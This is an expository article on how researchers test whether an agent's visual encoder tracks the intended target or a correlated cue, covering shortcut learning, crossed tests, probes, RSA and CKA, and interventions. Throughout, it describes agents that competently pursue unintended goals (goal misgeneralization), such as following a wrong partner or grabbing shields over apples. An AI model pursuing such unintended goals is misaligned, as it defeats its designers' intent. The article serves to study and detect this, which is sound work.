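# Measuring whether an agent's visual encoder represents the intended target

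## The question, and why training performance cannot answer it

A neural network that acts from images, such as one that plays a video game or controls a robot arm, turns each image into numbers and then uses them to choose an action. Its designers intend the action to depend on a particular object in the scene, such as a coin, a cup or one named in an instruction. Good training performance does not show that the action depends on that object, because something else may have appeared with it in every training image. Researchers test for this by looking inside the network or rearranging the scene, and their methods differ in what they can establish.

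A small invented case is enough to show the problem. An agent sees a picture of a room with a ball on the left or on the right. It moves left or right, and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the ball and 0 if it does not. In training, the background is blue whenever the ball is on the left and white whenever the ball is on the right. The ball's position is the target, meaning the feature of the situation on which the designers intend the agent to act. The background colour is a cue: it coincides with the target in training but is irrelevant to the intended task. (Much of the literature says "spurious feature" instead.)

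The encoder is the part of the agent's network that turns an image into a vector or grid of numbers. Those numbers, or the ones a later layer produces, are the image's representation. The head turns the representation into an action or an estimate of future reward. Researchers can often swap one part and keep the other. For example, *HARP-VLA* (2026), a robot learning paper, compares visual encoders by freezing each one and training a head of the same design on its output for 18 simulated manipulation tasks, so only the encoder differs between methods.

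Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a new task or new data, and it may update only a small part of the network. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced the classification head of an image-classification network with a layer that outputs 32 numbers, and fine-tuned only that layer. Such a layer can reweight and combine the features learned in the earlier training, but it cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers discarded.

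### Two agents with the same score

Training in the room with the ball could produce an agent that moves towards the ball. It could also produce one that moves left when it sees blue and right when it sees white, and would do the same in an empty room. The two agents choose the same action on every training image, so they earn the same reward on each. More training data or a held-out test set would not distinguish them if colour and ball position were paired in the same way, because the agents would still act identically on every image.

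*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a real counterpart of this case, in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance once position no longer went with shape. At least three rules fitted the training data: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The paper calls a rule a "shortcut" if it works on data like the training data but fails on systematically different data. For an agent, a shortcut is a learned rule that follows the cue instead of the target.

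When several rules fit the training data, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute which one the network learns to chance, such as the random initial weights, and to its inductive biases, meaning the preferences built in by its architecture and training method. Architecture alone can rule out some rules. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that better feedback does not determine which rule is learned, because even labels that are correct every time can leave two policies that perform equally well in training but differ outside it.

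The pairing also comes in degrees. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, write u for the factors that matter to the task and v for those that do not, and locate the opportunity for a shortcut in any training set where u and v are not independent. They measure the dependence as

2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

where H is the entropy of a factor and I is the information that one factor gives about the other. If the ball is on the left in half of the training images, H is 1 bit for the ball's side and 1 bit for the background. The background gives the side away completely, so I is also 1 bit and the score is 1, the maximum. Choosing the background by an independent coin toss would bring it to 0.

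A score below 1 means that some training images penalise the shortcut, though perhaps too few to matter. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could pick up shields for protection, but only apples earned a reward, so training contained the information needed to distinguish the goal of collecting apples from collecting shields. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters almost always around. In 200-step test episodes, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

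### The crossed test

The target and cue are paired in training. A crossed test recombines them so that they call for different actions. Two ball positions and two backgrounds give four kinds of image, and training contained only two of them.

| | Blue background | White background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball on the left | Seen in training. Ball-follower goes left; background-follower goes left. | Crossed. Ball-follower goes left; background-follower goes right. |
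| Ball on the right | Crossed. Ball-follower goes right; background-follower goes left. | Seen in training. Ball-follower goes right; background-follower goes right. |

The ball-follower succeeds on all the crossed images and the background-follower on none. If the agent always takes the same action in a given cell, four rules fit the training data, because training fixes the action in two cells and leaves the other two open. The remaining two rules are "go left on any unfamiliar combination" and "go right on any unfamiliar combination", and each succeeds in exactly one crossed cell. A tester who tried only the ball on the left against white would mistake an agent that goes left on any unfamiliar combination for a ball-follower.

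Both crossed cells therefore need testing, with a separate score for each. An average of 50% could come from a fixed habit, from guessing, or from an agent that weighs ball and background together. An average near 0% is much more informative, since an agent that was merely confused would score higher. Even then, the cause could be something that varies with the background colour, such as the picture's overall brightness.

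Xing and colleagues ran a test of this form on π0, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. They fine-tuned it on one instruction filmed from camera viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first instruction.

### Losing the goal and losing the skill

Suppose the room also has crates, and two agents have learned to steer around them. On a crossed image, with the ball on the left and a white background, one agent steers between the crates to the empty right-hand side, while the other runs into a crate and stays there. Both earn 0. The second agent no longer steers competently, so only the first is a case of goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those of training.

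Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, including a game agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. They formally define it as occurring when an agent earns little reward in a new environment and its path there is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed routine. They tested the definition in a small grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably travelled to the goal's former location, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers judge competence by watching the agent.

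Shah and colleagues add a third condition, that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their clearest example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and accumulated negative reward, scoring worse than if it had done nothing, although it could observe its reward.

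Shortcuts and goal misgeneralization overlap. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the difference as one of emphasis, with goal misgeneralization focusing on shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. The distinction hardly matters in the bare room, where a single move ends the episode, because "left on blue" is a shortcut and calling it a goal adds nothing. It starts to matter with the crates, because reaching the wrong side then takes skill.

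Both describe behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally. So a failed crossed test does not show whether the encoder does not represent the ball or the head does not use that information.

### Three questions about the inside of the agent

The question is whether the representation contains the target, meaning that the encoder's output alone is enough to work out where the ball is, whatever the image's background. If the representation does contain the ball's position, retraining the head may be enough to repair the agent, but no head can recover a position that the representation lacks.

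We can test whether the target or the cue dominates the geometry of the representation by treating each image's representation as a point in space and checking which points lie close together. The background dominates if images with a blue background cluster together wherever the ball is, and the ball dominates if images with the ball on the left cluster together whatever the background.

Do the agent's actions depend on the target? Move the ball, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the action changes.

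People often confuse what information a representation carries, what the head uses, and how the representation is arranged geometrically, but only one inference between them is safe. If moving the ball alone changes the action, the representation must carry at least some information about the ball, because the head has no other access to the image. If the action doesn't change, the representation may still carry that information, since the head can ignore it. Geometry doesn't show whether the ball is represented or used, because the background can account for most of the distance between points while the ball still makes a small, reliable difference, which is enough for the head to use. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* that a system may represent two signals equally well and use them equally often while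 one of them moves the representation much less.

Answering these questions requires crossed images, just as the test of behaviour does. The ball and the background vary together in the training images, so any information about the background in the representation is also information about the ball. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the same problem in comparisons between people and image classifiers. Shape and texture go together in natural photographs, which can hide the fact that people and classifiers rely on different features.

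### Two meanings of "representation alignment"

One use of the phrase "representation alignment" comes close to naming the property at issue. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) ask that a robot's representation capture everything about the task that matters to the person and leave out irrelevant aspects that merely correlate with it. Their proposed score penalises both the error in reconstructing the person's representation from the robot's with a linear map and the number of dimensions the robot's representation uses. Tian and colleagues instead define alignment through similarity. Given three videos, the encoder and the person should agree on which of two is more like the third.

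Such a score has the same problem as the room example. Suppose the person's representation is just the ball's side. Because background colour and ball's side are perfectly paired in the training images, an encoder that outputs only the background colour scores exactly as well on them as one that outputs only the ball's side. Bobu and colleagues avoid this in theory by summing over all possible situations, including those where the pairing is broken, but the training set contains none of these.

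In its other use, representational alignment means agreement with another network. During fine-tuning, researchers penalize the policy when its intermediate features differ from those of a frozen teacher network, which they remove after training. People's views of what is relevant affect this penalty only through the choice of teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, which covers both uses.

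An encoder can match what its designers intended or match a general-purpose vision network, and neither match implies the other. An encoder that outputs only which side the ball is on captures what its designers intended, but it resembles hardly any general-purpose vision network, because those networks also encode walls, textures and lighting. An encoder that faithfully reproduces such a network's features also reproduces its emphasis, which may be on the background.

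Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, tested how matching a teacher affects π0.5, another robot policy built on a vision-language model. They used eleven off-the-shelf vision encoders as teachers. None raised the policy's success rate in ordinary scenes by more than 1 percentage point, and all lowered it by 10 to 39 points in scenes with added distractors and random textures and lighting. They argue that a policy has to separate scenes that look alike but call for different actions. Shifting a block by a few centimetres changes the grasp, while a new table texture does not. A teacher can recognise the block in every image and still miss its offset from the gripper.

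To support this, they measured whether experts act alike in scenes that a teacher's features place close together. Across fourteen teachers, this correlated strongly with the policy's success in the altered scenes (r = 0.87). The sample is small, though, and three of the fourteen were reference teachers, including a policy trained on the altered scenes, which probably widened the range. In ordinary scenes the correlation was weaker (r = 0.49) and not statistically significant. The difference between policies is harder to attribute to the sample. Using DINOv2, a common vision encoder, as the teacher made π0.5 worse but improved OpenVLA-OFT, whose own features had scored below DINOv2's on the same measure.

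## Probes, similarity measures and interventions on one small example

Suppose that the encoder in the room with the ball turns each picture into two numbers,

h = (T, 3Z).

The target T is +1 if the ball is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The cue Z is +1 if the background is blue and −1 if it is white. The encoder outputs two numbers, T and 3Z. Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each number rarely represents just one feature. With only two numbers, we can calculate every measurement by hand and compare it with an answer we already know.

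| State | Representation h | Seen in training? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball left, blue | (1, 3) | Yes |
| Ball left, white | (1, −3) | No |
| Ball right, blue | (−1, 3) | No |
| Ball right, white | (−1, −3) | Yes |

The first number in the representation gives the ball's exact position, whatever the background. Changing the background moves the point by 6, while moving the ball to the other side moves it by only 2, so the background affects distances between representations more than the ball's position does. We don't yet know whether the agent uses the ball's position to act, because that depends on the head.

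### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a named feature from a frozen representation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. In this example, it outputs "left" if the sum is positive and "right" if it is negative. Training on all four states, with the ball's true side as the label, can produce weights of 1 and 0, which make the probe right every time. A probe with weights of 0 and 1 predicts the background equally well.

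Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and any positive mixture of the two classify both training states correctly, so the training method determines which weights the probe learns. A maximum-margin probe uses the boundary farthest from the nearest training points. Here that boundary is perpendicular to the line between (1, 3) and (−1, −3), so the weights are proportional to (1, 3). Logistic regression trained by gradient descent from zero produces weights in the same proportions, because every step adds a multiple of (1, 3).

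With weights of 1 and 3, the sum is 1 + 9 = 10 for the ball on the left against blue and −10 for the ball on the right against white, so the probe scores 100% on the training states. On the crossed states, the sum is 1 − 9 = −8 for the ball on the left against white, so the probe outputs "right", and 8 for the ball on the right against blue, so it outputs "left". The probe scores 0% on these states, although another linear probe read the ball's position perfectly from the same encoder.

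The size of the second number causes the failure. If the encoder output (T, 0.5Z) instead, the same procedure would give weights proportional to (1, 0.5). The sum for the ball on the left against white would be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the probe would be right on all four states. Researchers often rescale every number to the same variance before they train a probe. Here, that would turn h into (T, Z) and make the sum zero on both crossed states, so the probe could not decide between the two answers.

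Some researchers add a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, to see which few numbers the probe uses. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) restates an old statistical result that this penalty picks arbitrarily among features that vary together. On the two training states, the rescaled numbers T and Z are identical, so the penalty is the same for any split of the weight between them. Without rescaling, the penalty is lower when the probe uses the larger number, so the probe reads only the background.

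So a probe trained on paired images can fail on crossed ones even when the encoder represents the target. It can also succeed on paired images when the encoder outputs something that doesn't include the target, such as 3Z alone. Similarly, *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts to language models were nearly perfect on familiar datasets and much worse on unseen ones. The probe therefore needs crossed images for both training and testing.

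### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Crossed pictures address the confusion between ball and background, but a sufficiently flexible probe can also compute the label itself from information in the representation. Suppose the label is whether the combination of ball and background occurred in training. The positive states are then (1, 3) and (−1, −3), which sit at opposite corners of a rectangle, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe gets at most three of the four states right. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer between input and output, can get all four right by combining the two numbers in the representation, for example by approximating their product.

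Hewitt and Liang (2019) note in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input. Judged by such a probe's accuracy, the raw pixels represent the ball's position as well as any encoder's output does.

Their remedy is a control task, which has the same inputs and the same set of possible outputs as the real one, but random labels. In their main example the real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They define

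selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the MLP could have got much of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

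Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise.

There are arguments for both linear and MLP probes. A linear probe finds information that is easy to extract, and it has little capacity to compute the feature itself. But a network may encode a useful feature nonlinearly, and a linear probe would then miss it. For an agent, the choice can depend on the head. If the head is a single linear layer, it cannot use a feature that only an MLP can extract. If several layers follow, they may well extract the feature as the MLP does. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result from a linear probe weak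 evidence of absence, because it establishes only that the feature is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) built a probe that scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation contains no information about the control task because the labels are random. But a representation that preserves a word's identity contains the information needed to look up that word's random label.

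Random labels detect only memorising, which is a bigger limitation for an agent with a possible shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but the room is a counterexample. With 1,000 paired training pictures and the encoder that outputs only 3Z, a probe for the ball's side scores 100%. If each picture gets a random label instead, no probe can do much better than 50%, because the representation takes only two values. Selectivity is therefore about 50 points, close to the maximum for two equally common labels, even though the encoder has no separate information about the ball.

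A control can instead target a suspected confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether patching in a given hidden state from a language model's reasoning would succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

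The same control works in the room if we shuffle the ball's side among pictures with the same background. In the paired pictures, the ball is on the left in every blue one, so shuffling changes nothing. The control probe also scores 100%, and selectivity falls to zero. If all four states are equally common, the control probe scores about 50% on the shuffled labels, while the real probe still scores 100%. The control leads to the right conclusion in both cases, but the result can be favourable only if the tester has crossed pictures.

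### Probing an agent in a text maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of probe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square in mazes of 7×7 to 15×15 cells. The model received each maze as text, with one symbol per cell, rather than as an image.

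Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before it started to reason. Given these activations and the coordinates of one cell, a probe classified the cell as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding. Repeating this for every cell produced a map. An MLP probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70% of cells correctly, and a linear probe 39.1%. Their conference poster breaks the result down by maze size, and 39.1% appears to be the linear probe's best score, with 20% to 32% on the smaller mazes. They conclude that the model probably encodes the maze nonlinearly.

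The gap does not establish that, because the probe's design put the linear version at a disadvantage. A linear probe can only add a contribution from the activations to one from the coordinates, so it cannot use the coordinates to select which activations to read. In any given maze, the cells it assigns to a class therefore form a single convex region. Walls are scattered around a maze, so the linear probe would map them poorly even if the model represented every cell with a separate number. Training a separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

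The MLP probe found most agent and goal cells (83% to 99% of the goals, depending on maze size), but it also gave those labels to neighbouring cells, so at most 30% of the cells it marked as agent or goal were correct.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the agent's moves against these maps. Averaged over maze sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which they take as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze. But about 87% of all moves were optimal in the real maze, so the real maze predicted the agent's behaviour better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on maze size, were optimal in the real one. As Arghal and colleagues suggest, many of the map's errors probably come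 from the probe, or from the step that reduces a blurred location to a single cell.

They also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten actions, varying the decoder's size as a control. They argue that a larger decoder should do better if it is solving the maze itself. After the model had reasoned, a two-layer decoder predicted the first action correctly in 66.5% of cases, compared with 50.6% for one layer, and four layers brought no consistent improvement. This is some evidence that the decoders weren't solving the maze, but with 3,000 training trajectories, a larger decoder could also do worse because it overfits.

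### Similarity measures

A probe tests whether a feature can be decoded from anywhere in the representation. Similarity measures compare how two representations arrange the same inputs. One of the two can be a simple reference, such as which side the ball is on.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two tables of pairwise distances. For the encoder, the entry for states i and j is the Euclidean distance

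d(i, j) = ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖.

The target table has a 0 where two states have the ball on the same side and a 1 where they do not. The cue table does the same for the background. The RSA score used here is the Pearson correlation between the encoder's distances and one of these reference tables, over all six pairs of the four states.

| What differs within the pair | Number of pairs | Distance in h | Target table | Cue table |
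| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Background only | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 6.32 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is −0.44 with the target table and 0.998 with the cue table. The two reference tables correlate at −0.5 with each other over these six pairs, so an encoder that output only the background would score −0.5 for the target. Adding the ball's position, in a form that a linear probe can read without error, raises the score by 0.06. The negative score therefore doesn't show that the encoder ignores the ball or reverses its position. The encoder would fail the triplet test of Tian and colleagues for the ball, because the ball on the left against blue lies closer to the ball on the right against blue than to the ball on the left against white. Nearest neighbours in h require opposite actions, so the encoder would also do poorly on the measure that Zhang and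 colleagues used on teachers.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how far two representations give the same inputs the same pattern of similarities. Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing the layers of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X and Y be tables with one row per input and one column per number in the representation, with the mean of each column subtracted. The linear version is

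CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In words, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains it, the score is high when pairs of points with a large inner product in one representation also have a large inner product in the other.

For the target, X holds the four values of h and Y the four values of T. XᵀY has the entries 4 and 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. XᵀX has 4 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √(16 + 1296), or about 36.2. YᵀY is 4, so the score is 16 / (36.2 × 4) = 0.11. For the cue, the numerator is 12² = 144 and the score is 0.99.

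| | Target, all four states | Cue, all four states | Target, training states | Cue, training states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | −0.44 | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.11 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

On the two training states, where T and Z are identical, both measures give a perfect score to target and cue alike. (For RSA this takes several pictures of each state, since two points have only one distance between them.)

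### What moves a similarity score

With crossed pictures, RSA and CKA correctly show that the background dominates the geometry of h. But their scores can also change when the information in the encoder and the agent's behaviour both stay the same.

Multiplying every number in h by 10, or rotating the whole representation, leaves linear CKA unchanged. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that stretching one number relative to the other generally changes the score. If the encoder produced (T, Z/3) instead of (T, 3Z), the scores would swap, to 0.99 for the target and 0.11 for the cue, yet a head that multiplied the second number by 9 would act exactly as before. Duplicating a feature can also change the scores. An encoder that stored the ball's position nine times, next to a single copy of 3Z, would score 0.71 for both features without containing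 any new information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that linear CKA has no guaranteed minimum even when two networks compute exactly the same function.

Unrelated features can also lower CKA. Suppose the room has a lamp that is lit in half of the pictures of each kind, and the encoder adds a third number that is +10 when the lamp is lit and −10 when it is not. CKA for the background drops from 0.99 to 0.09, although the second number has not changed. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives this effect for random noise, which can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations.

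Small samples push the score up. If an encoder gives each of the four states its own long list of random numbers, all four points lie about equally far apart, and their arrangement favours neither the ball nor the background. Linear CKA is still about 0.58 for each, five times what h scores for the ball. With a thousand states it would be about 0.03. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this sensitivity to the ratio of features to samples among the known biases of CKA. A common correction replaces the quantities in the formula with unbiased estimates, so that a score near zero means no more agreement than chance. The result is often called "unbiased CKA", but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has no unbiased estimator and propose a related distance that has one.

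Networks produce imbalances like the example's factor of 3 without anyone building them in. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other highly nonlinear. The network reported both correctly on every held-out example. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. The ratio is similar in h, where the background accounts for 90% of the variance and the ball for 10%.

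This imbalance was enough to make RSA misleading. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In the experiments reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple linear features.

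The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. These were mostly small networks with artificial inputs, though Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks. A background that fills the picture is plausibly easier to learn than the position of a ball, in which case it would also take up more of the variance.

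CKA is still useful for the job it was designed for. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) recounts that, given two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, CKA reliably matched each layer with its counterpart where several other measures failed. Matching layers is a much coarser task than determining which of two features an agent acts on.

Two networks with a high CKA can also differ in local geometry, meaning which points are each other's nearest neighbours. The encoders (T, 1.1Z) and (T, 0.9Z) are an example. Each state's nearest neighbour has the same background in the first encoder, but has the ball on the same side in the second. Every nearest neighbour is therefore different, yet linear CKA between the two encoders is 0.98, and a probe that reads the first number works on both.

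Chan and colleagues found this pattern in language models. They compared a model before and after long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. CKA between the two versions stayed high, and a linear probe for the topic of news articles, trained on the original version's representations, carried over well to the new one. But the two versions' sets of nearest neighbours overlapped less. As a share of all the points in either set, the overlap was only 0.455 for the five nearest (roughly three shared neighbours) and 0.577 for the fifty nearest. The two versions could group similar inputs differently and still support the same linear readout.

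Supervised fine-tuning gave very different results. The model's overlap with its starting point was between 0.05 and 0.13, CKA fell, and the probe transferred less well. All of these models process text, and the probe tested a single task, so the effects may differ in size for a robot's visual encoder. Chan and colleagues use CKA only to describe global geometry, and warn that it can change without a large change in what the network does.

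### Interventions

Probes and similarity measures use the encoder's output as data, so they give the same results for any two agents that share an encoder. Suppose two such agents have different heads. One head moves left when the first number in h is positive, and the other moves left when the sum of the two numbers is positive. Both agents reach the ball every time in training. On the crossed states, the first-number head still follows the ball. The sum head moves right when the sum is 1 − 3 = −2 and left when it is −1 + 3 = 2, so it follows the background.

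*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists several objections to probing, including that probes can find features the model does not use. The first-number head is an example, because a probe decodes the background perfectly from h but the head does not use it.

In an intervention, researchers change an internal activation to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. For example, they could start from a picture with the ball on the left and a blue background, and replace one of the two numbers with its value from the other training picture.

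| What the head receives | First-number head | Sum head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 3), unchanged | Left | Left |
| (1, −3), second number swapped | Left | Right |
| (−1, 3), first number swapped | Right | Left |

Swapping the second number changes only the sum head's action, and swapping the first changes only the first-number head's action. Replacing both at once would change both actions and distinguish the two heads no better than training did.

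In this example, the swapped vectors are exactly what the encoder produces for the crossed pictures, so the intervention gives the same result as a crossed test without requiring crossed pictures. That would help where crossed scenes are hard to stage. But the tester has to know which number encodes the background. The tester cannot learn this from the two training pictures, because both numbers change sign together, so crossed pictures or some other source of knowledge about the encoder would be needed.

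The size of the change also matters. Consider a head that adds the first number to 0.2 times the second. For the ball on the left, the sum is 1.6 against blue and 0.4 against white. The agent goes toward the ball in all four states, although the background can narrow the margin of its choice. Researchers have also measured this margin in robot policies. If a tester set the second number to −30, the sum would be −5 and the agent would go right. The background would then appear to control the action, but the encoder never produces a value of −30. Testers can avoid such extremes by taking replacement values from other real inputs, as researchers have done with a maze-playing agent.

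Interventions can also miss a feature that the agent uses. Suppose an encoder stores a copy of the ball's position in each of three numbers, and the head uses the majority value. Swapping any one of the numbers never changes the action, even though swapping all three always does.

Arghal and colleagues may have met a case of this kind in their text mazes. They paired 7×7 mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and shared no optimal first move, and kept only pairs in which the model moved optimally in both. Then they copied activations from one maze's run into the other's, at the tokens that described the maze and at the points before and after the reasoning, including those where their probes had worked. Copying a single layer changed the model's action in none of 456 runs. Copying all layers at once did change it if the copy covered the maze tokens or the token just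 before the answer. In a control where both mazes had the same optimal move, copying left the action unchanged in all 144 runs, so the procedure was not simply disrupting the model.

They interpret this as a sign that the information is spread across layers. The results would also fit if the map decoded at the end of the prompt were a by-product and the model instead used the maze tokens directly to choose a move. Copying every layer at the maze tokens does not distinguish between these explanations, because it is nearly equivalent to replacing the maze in the prompt with the other one. Lampinen and colleagues adopt the criterion that a pattern of activity counts as a representation only if researchers can reliably decode the feature from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. In single layers, the maze map has so far met only the decoding condition.

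## Colour or shape: which feature an agent learns when both mark the goal

In the room, a tester could change the background without changing the ball. But colour and shape belong to the same object, and an agent that always sees them together can use either to find it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in randomly generated mazes, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent generally went to the gem. If its designers wanted it to find lines, it was using colour as a cue instead of following the intended shape.

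Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with that test. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent receives a copy shrunk to 64 × 64. Shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so the agent often had no line to choose. The gem and the original line were also slightly different yellows.

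A simpler version used 5 × 5 mazes with pure colours and no dead ends, so an agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let the researchers train over 1,000. Within each set-up, they varied only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained the first 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each in 1,000 new mazes. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random agent took 96, so short episodes meant that an agent had kept its skill. An agent heading for one object crossed the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

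All the agents had learned the same task in the same kind of maze. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem.

### Which colour channel the agent uses

The agent receives an image as three grids of brightness values, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line by using either of those two channels and ignoring the other. On a black background, the objects look like this:

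| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel can see the yellow gem but not the red line, so it goes to the gem. An observer may mistake this for a preference for colour over shape.

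To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

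The suggested explanation is that the agents that chose the green line over the yellow gem relied on the green channel. But both objects are equally bright in that channel, so brightness alone cannot explain the choice. These agents must also have used shape, or something correlated with it, such as the number of lit pixels.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a different batch of 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization because the line is visible in only one channel. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, a result the paper doesn't explain. The split can't come from agents learning different channels, because only one was available in training. The gem matched the training goal's colour and the line matched its shape, so the seed seems to have determined which of these features each agent learned.

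Of 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If 1 training run in 500 produces such an agent, a batch of 100 runs will contain none about 82% of the time. A crossed test of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another network from the same training procedure.

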